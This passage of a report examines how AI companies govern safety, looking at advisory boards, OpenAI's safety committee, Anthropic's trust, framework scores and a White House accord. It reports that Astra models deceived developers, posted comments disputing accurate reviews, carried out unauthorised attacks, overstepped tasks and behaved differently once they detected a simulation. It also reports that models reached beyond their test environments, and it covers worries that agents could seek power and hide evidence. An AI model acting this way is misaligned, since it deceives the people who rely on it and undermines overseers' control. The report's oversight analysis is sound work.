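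A company can reduce these drawbacks by limiting the board's veto to a few steps, such as writing to the main training code, copying model weights and restarting after a serious incident. For everything else, the board's recommendation could take effect after 48 hours unless a named executive overrides it in writing and gives reasons to the directors and, where secrecy allows, the public. The executive stays responsible for the decision, and the company can still move quickly. OpenAI's directors have a committee that can hold back a release, but most of the steps subject to the veto would happen well before a release.

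## Safety boards at AI companies so far

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and closed it about a week later, before it could review anything. The closure followed protests over the appointments of Kay Coles James, president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, head of a drone company.

Axon's ethics board lasted three years. In June 2022, without consulting the board, the company announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned, and Axon then put the plan on hold. The members may have achieved more by resigning than by advising, although a board can use mass resignation only once.

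OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to approve major releases of the models they shared. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Someone at Microsoft may have thought that a small test didn't count as a deployment. A charter can make clear that such tests need approval by requiring it for any test on people outside the company.

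OpenAI's directors had far more power than any advisory board. On 17 November 2023 they fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. As Stokel-Walker recounts, Altman returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the firing. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and investors.

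### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of its first members, so he would have been reviewing his own decisions. That September, after the committee's 90-day review of the company's safety processes, OpenAI made it independent of management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: Zico Kolter, the chair and head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

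OpenAI's leaders brief its safety committee on safety tests of major models, and the committee has regular contact with the safety and security staff. It approves the framework that sets the criteria for launching a model. Together with the full board, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. One of its early tasks was to review the launch criteria and test results for o1, a reasoning model.

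The committee gained authority in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The committee sits within the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the committee could require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. This is a firmer basis than a charter that the directors can rewrite, because the attorney general is a party to the agreement.

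Normally, a group of employees first assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the committee can intervene after that decision.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, which reduces that risk in his case.

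Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026 as a foundation director who can observe the commercial board's meetings but not vote. He previously helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback at OpenAI. He later founded the research organisation that METR grew out of, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He is highly qualified to oversee an AI research system, though he has had ties to most of the organisations involved.

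In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He offers these figures as a rough statement of his beliefs. They imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the annual risk to rise.

Christiano's main concern is automated AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might fully automate such research within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. After that, each improvement in AI would produce more and better AI researchers. Six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train agents to maximize reward, which he thinks could lead the agents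 to seek power and hide evidence of what they have done.

Christiano doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable. He wants outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a hard standard for a committee that meets in private to satisfy.

### The committee and the Astra models

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some development of its GPT-6 Astra model and tightened restrictions on testing it (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). On 1 September the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached the threshold.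 The company began a phased release on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out the same day. It is more than 70 pages long, but its section on internal deployment is less than a page. Other sections are also relevant to research systems, including one on agents that communicate with each other when they shouldn't and one on forecasting misbehaviour from the company's in-house coding traffic.

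On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its task.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but objects that a private company made it. He also cites a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published the same day on GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.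 It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

Jackson's article doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have pressed for the pause in August and the cancellation in September, or it may have heard about them after executives had decided. It doesn't appear to have publicly overruled Altman on any model, but it wouldn't need to if it got its way in private. OpenAI could clear this up without revealing any secrets by publishing the date the committee reviewed each major model and whether it asked for changes.

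The committee's record on internal systems is weaker and easier to judge. In the Hugging Face case, its publicly announced role was to oversee the review after the attack.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The main power of Anthropic's trust is to choose company directors, and it does not review models. Its special class of shares lets it appoint and remove four of the seven directors, a number that Anthropic increased in stages. In 2025, for example, it appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

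The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first trustees, who came from global health, policy research and AI safety. Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees serve for one year at a time and elect their own successors. Because the other trustees decide on renewal, rather than management, the one-year terms are less of a concern than they would usually be.

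Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder votes, which lets them elect the three directors the trust doesn't appoint. New investors who want faster releases therefore can't take over the board of directors, but they also can't remove a founder who takes too many risks. Only the trust's appointees could do that. They outnumber the founders' directors four to three, so the trust loses the vote if one appointee sides with the founders' directors.

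It isn't clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier had not seen anything in the company's prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the directors. If the trustees objected to a release, they could replace some directors, who could in turn replace the chief executive. This would be too drastic for most disagreements and too slow for decisions due within days, such as whether to give 400 agents access to the training code.

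Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the members of OpenAI's committee, but they can't stop a release themselves, as the committee can. They have to persuade the company's directors to do it, and they probably know less about the model than the directors do. The founders would still find it hard to weaken the trust quietly, because changing its structure requires several parties to agree.

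### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on its own staff for safety review. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a model's development or deployment should go ahead, and on what conditions. A separate AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from more advanced systems. Because the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews development as well as deployment, its remit suits AI research systems better than that of a board that reviews only releases. But its members are reviewing their own employer's projects, and they can only make recommendations. Google DeepMind did let outsiders examine its safety case on scheming, but it did not give them a standing role.

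Microsoft has an internal committee called Aether that advises its leaders on AI. Meta's 2025 safety framework left decisions about risky models to senior executives, and xAI promised in its own framework to make specific staff responsible for specific risks. Meta's Oversight Board is far more independent than any of these, but it deals with social media posts.

Neither these companies nor OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have safety advisory boards for their AI research systems. They instead have directors, trustees, employees and, increasingly, visiting evaluators.

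### What twelve companies promised in writing

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the published safety policies of 12 developers. Assessors from the non-profit SaferAI gave each company a percentage score on 65 criteria, taken from risk management in AI and in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They supported each score with reasons and quotations from the policy, then weighted the results. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

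They also worked out the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Imaginary company with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which is fairly good news because a company that wants a better committee or audit function can copy one from a competitor. Nobody yet knows how to analyse the risks of frontier AI well.

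Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail, for which it scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median score for this was zero. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for a board risk committee. The assessors concluded that independent oversight was "largely absent".

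They also criticised how much the policies leave to the company's discretion. Under many policies, the company "may consider" a pause, but it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Several policies measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall everywhere at once without any company breaking its own policy. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

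These scores measure whether companies have made written commitments, not how good the commitments are or whether companies keep them, and the assessors acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A comparison of policies can also miss powers written down elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's promise to let its committee halt a release is in the memorandum with California. So the scores are probably a better measure of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how safe it is.

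### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord in the context of incidents at the companies that signed it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Under the two-page accord, companies should prevent their models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.

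The accord has four layers but no dates for them. Stan reports that in early December the companies agreed on some dates with the government's AI task force.

| Layer | What the company should do | What it promised in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
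| Internal monitoring | Have a team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from all of these and see that problems get fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

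The scheme has three strengths. It applies to training, so a company can't exempt a system by never releasing it. Auditors report to the directors' committee, which makes it harder for managers to hide a bad finding. The scheme also separates the people who run the controls from those who check them.

But there are no penalties. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The December promises are also easy to keep without achieving much. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if the auditor never finished the job, because nobody has set a date for the results. A company whose directors' committee never met could still claim to have kept its promise, which was only to aim to hold a meeting.

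NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, already had a safety committee made up of directors. Critics quoted in the article objected to the accord's vague wording and wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The accord itself suggests that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

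Trump also talked about setting up a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, but named no members (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). A government that awards many contracts and permits can pressure companies without a formal penalty, but outsiders can't predict when it will.

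### A standards authority run by the companies

Days before the accord, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a safety standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would operate without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

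Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned standards authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

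Certifying auditors could be the most useful of these functions, because almost anyone can now claim to be qualified. But it may come too late for the accord, because the six companies will have hired their auditors by 31 December if they keep their promise, possibly before the authority exists. They would then have a reason to favour certification standards that their own auditors already meet.

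FINRA is a less reassuring precedent than it sounds. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it by law, it can fine or expel them, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Nobody has yet explained what powers a version without government oversight would have over its members. If a company could leave whenever it disliked a ruling, the authority would be in much the same position as an advisory board, except that the companies it judged would also have founded it.

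### What the law requires of outside review

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring outside review. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is comparable to one already known to be safe enough, or the developer searched for suitable evaluators and found none. They also agree to put someone in charge of overseeing the models' risks. This can be a committee of directors or an independent council, so a safety advisory board could do it. Signing is voluntary, since companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

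California's SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and neither did New York's RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and how they use outside assessors. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

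Fining a company for breaking its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. If its safety framework commits to an outside review of every large agent system, the company takes on legal risk each time it skips one. It can avoid almost all of that risk by writing that it "may consider" a review instead. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum, such as one outside review a year of the systems that do AI research.

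### Who covers AI research inside the company

| Body | Independence | Access | Authority | Internal research systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Fair; no executives, but some members may sit on both boards | Good; briefings, contact with staff, full reports from some outside evaluators | Can halt a release | Oversees development, but its clearest power concerns releases |
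| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Good; no financial stake, and trustees elect their successors | Unclear, and probably limited | Appoints four of seven directors | Only through those directors |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Poor; members are employees | Probably good | Recommends | Yes, as part of development |
| Committees under the accord | Depends on who picks the directors | Reports from staff and auditors | Whatever the full board delegates | Yes, including training |
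| Auditors under the accord | Depends on their contracts | Not yet known | Gives a judgement | Yes, where the company's controls apply |
| Planned standards authority | Poor so far; the companies are founding it | Not yet known | Not yet known | Perhaps through incident reports |

On paper, these bodies cover AI companies' work better than they did when companies thought mainly about releases. However, the bodies with the broadest coverage have the least proven authority, and the one with the clearest veto power holds it over releases.

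OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive and too inclined to overstep, but said it would use the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6. A model with those faults could do more damage inside the company, where it might have access to training code, than in a customer's chat window. Jackson notes that the public has to take OpenAI's word that it will build those versions without another breach.

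OpenAI's directors could extend the safety committee's power to models used internally by requiring its approval before such a model gets access to training code or other agents. This would fit the company's existing rules, which require safeguards both during development and at release once a model reaches the Critical threshold.
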